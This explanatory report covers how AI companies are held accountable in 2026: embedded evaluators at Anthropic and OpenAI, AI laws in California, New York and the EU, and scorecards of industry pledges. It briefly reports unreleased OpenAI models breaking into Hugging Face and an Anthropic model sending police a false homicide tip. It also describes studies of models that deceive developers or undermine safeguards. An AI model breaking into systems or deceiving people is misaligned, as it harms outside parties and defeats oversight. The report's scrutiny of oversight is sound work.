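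Anthropic started with the nonprofit METR, whose six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may tell readers whether it thought a redaction was justified.

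According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), this arrangement exists because the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, some of which would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can vouch for the conclusion.

METR's first results after the announcement show both the value and the limits of this. On 5 November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with private data had publicly questioned whether a company had noticed its models crossing its own threshold, a kind of scrutiny that no charter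 or trust has yet produced.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, requires readers to take a lot on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible because rivals would want to know how a company accelerates its research. But for this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR lists what it could not discuss, so readers can see where information is missing.

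Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with people from the laboratories. An accountant with such ties to a client would have to hand the audit to someone else. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

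METR's willingness to disagree in public counts somewhat against the worry about friendships, but not against the point about authority. A bank supervisor works for the state, can demand documents by law and can order the bank to change what it does. METR can publish but has no such powers, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Anthropic has also hired a much larger evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it isn't an obvious choice to investigate whether they are adopting it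 too fast.

### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a separate task. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training rewards a model for undermining its safeguards, whether tests can provoke it to try, whether it has tried during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor training and report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

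The fourth, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish the requests and refusals. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce, and Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves.

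Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, so the committee has a source of information that doesn't depend on managers. It badly needed one before the Hugging Face incident. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

The public will get less information, because OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released either. If Transluce found another such model in December, it could tell the committee but not the people whose systems were at risk.

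OpenAI had also set out principles for safety assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include giving the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers have long done the same for software companies. This works well for a bug that an engineer can patch, but less well for a finding that the company should not have trained the model.

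Several safety researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably deter employees with serious complaints. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

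Tomek Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he isn't neutral, but he had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he knows what evaluators need. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

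Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible organisations without being forced to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls clearly short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees about the facts, describing its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

These assessments are better timed than almost anything else the companies have agreed to, because they examine training and internal use while the company can still change the model. But their scope is narrow. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic's evaluators test models and their defences. Neither company has invited an economist to work alongside the people who decide what to train next, although the practical arrangements would be the same.

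### Plans for self-government

The six companies that signed the accord are also working on ways to police themselves and perhaps each other. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a national self-governing structure forming "slowly but surely". So far the structure varies by company. It is voluntary, and Trump has endorsed it because he doesn't want new regulations.

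Self-regulation has worked fairly well elsewhere. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects and grades every plant. The grades affect what operators pay for insurance, and operators have a strong reason to care about the worst plant in the country, since another accident could close every plant. But the institute has the backing of a federal regulator that can shut down a reactor. An AI body would have no such backing, and ordering a member to delay a model would also raise the antitrust problem that the companies already face.

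The White House has kept some authority over AI companies. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the administration told AI companies that they must report security incidents and repair the damage. It called this process "not optional", though it had praised a voluntary system only weeks earlier.

VandeHei and Allen count the companies' plans to share their wealth as part of the same experiment. Just before its stock market listing, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to its public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Including earlier pledges by founders and employees, about 20% of Anthropic's shares are meant for the public good. Musk has promised every American child a share of SpaceX, worth $10.5 billion in total, or roughly $140 per child. Altman prefers to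 give the government a stake.

These sums are large enough to matter, and they are the companies' most concrete response so far to the fear that AGI will concentrate wealth. But the donors decide who benefits. Musk's plan, for example, reaches only American children.

### What the law now requires

Some measures that were once voluntary are now compulsory in California and Europe, and soon will be in New York. China has a separate system of compulsory ethics reviews.

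| Law | Status in December 2026 | Effects it covers | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophes | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Catastrophes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

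SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

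SB 53 gives a company a legal duty to comply with its own policy. The joint pledges created no such duty. But the company still writes the policy and can change it if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI's promise to halt a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, so the duty may not cover that promise. However, SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks.

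Under SB 53, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so mass unemployment doesn't qualify. The same definition limits the law's protection for whistleblowers. An employee who warns of a danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk is covered, but an economist who reports that managers suppressed a forecast of job losses would have to rely on other protections.

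New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law, but the governor and legislature brought the two close together. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The fines in both states are small for a company the size of Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

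The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. A developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks from the model's reach or from its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how. Signatories must always examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the code's examples include the concentration of power and threats to economic security, public mental health and democratic processes.

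This is the only binding text in the West that requires a developer to consider concentrated power. The company sends its assessment to the European Commission's AI Office before it puts the model on the European market, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model as well as impose a fine. On paper, the EU therefore has an assessment before release, an outside reviewer and the power to block a model. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

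The code leaves a gap by giving the developer discretion over some risks. The developer must analyse the four named dangers but only has to *consider* the rest, and it decides whether, say, the effect on employment amounts to a systemic risk. A company that concluded it didn't would still have followed the procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, though the Act still applies to Meta.

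The AI Act also requires public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Developers don't have to write such an assessment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027.

In the United States, Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, Duball reports. Private lawsuits fill a little of the gap. A class action over the Hugging Face incident accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law, which, unlike SB 53, private parties can enforce.

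### Did the companies keep their word?

The most careful check on the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang and colleagues (2025). They broke each of the eight commitments into specific requirements and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

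The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54% (17 × 16 ÷ 5). The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Publishing a full description of a company's defences would help thieves, and some firms on the list don't train frontier models and have little to steal. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require disclosures that others can verify.

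OpenAI had published more than its competitors, so its first-place score of 83% was accurate. But less than a year later its models broke into Hugging Face, which would have badly surprised a reader who took the score as a measure of safety.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory agreed to publish a framework by February 2025. Only 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by the end of 2025. xAI met the deadline with a document marked as a draft. Z.ai still had not published a framework in June 2026, more than two years after signing.

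*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 52%, so the low scores are not due only to criteria that nobody could meet. Almost none of the frameworks included a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate or the capability at which it would pause development, though both were close to the core of what the companies had promised in Seoul.

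There has also been at least one public accusation of a breach. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and publishing its safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It had called the first release experimental, and the commitments don't define "release". The dispute ended there because nobody was responsible for settling it.

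### The AI Safety Index

The broadest regular assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer 2026 edition appeared in July. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Up to 3 June, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, test results and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded each company from A to F in six areas. Each reviewer chose their own weights, and the final grades are averages.

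Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas, including governance. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of Europe all failed. Mistral came last, even though it is subject to the strictest law.

The reviewers criticized even the company ranked first in governance. They want Anthropic to restore its old promise to pause and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' consent.

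Companies got their worst grades for existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of AI that outperforms people. The highest grade was a C-, and most companies got a D or lower. The reviewers judged the existing efforts "entirely inadequate". They argued that "detection is not prevention" and objected that much of the research is about detecting dangerous models.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own, sometimes by making them depend on competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Readers can check this finding by comparing the old and new texts, without relying on anyone's judgment of quality as they would with a grade.

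The Index says little about wider social effects, and its main findings don't mention employment or inequality. They do cover the companies' turn to military work. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

Google DeepMind objected to an earlier edition of the Index, published in July 2025, saying that its safety work went well beyond what the Index captured. That must be partly true, as it is for any company that keeps security measures secret or doesn't answer every question. The graders also have views of their own. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Russell signed. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose staff help to run the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. A panel of labour economists or hospital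 managers would have looked for different things, though this doesn't make the grades wrong.

Grades also become outdated quickly. The evidence for the Summer 2026 edition ends before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and released Astra, and before any company hosted an embedded evaluator.

It is much easier to prove from public documents that a company broke a promise than that it kept one. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that Z.ai's framework is missing, which is a plain breach. But only insiders have the records needed to check whether Anthropic's weights are safe from theft, or whether a committee at OpenAI read the warning before the test continued. Transluce is due to finish its six weeks at OpenAI in January, and outsiders may learn more from its list of what it asked to see and was refused than from another letter grade.
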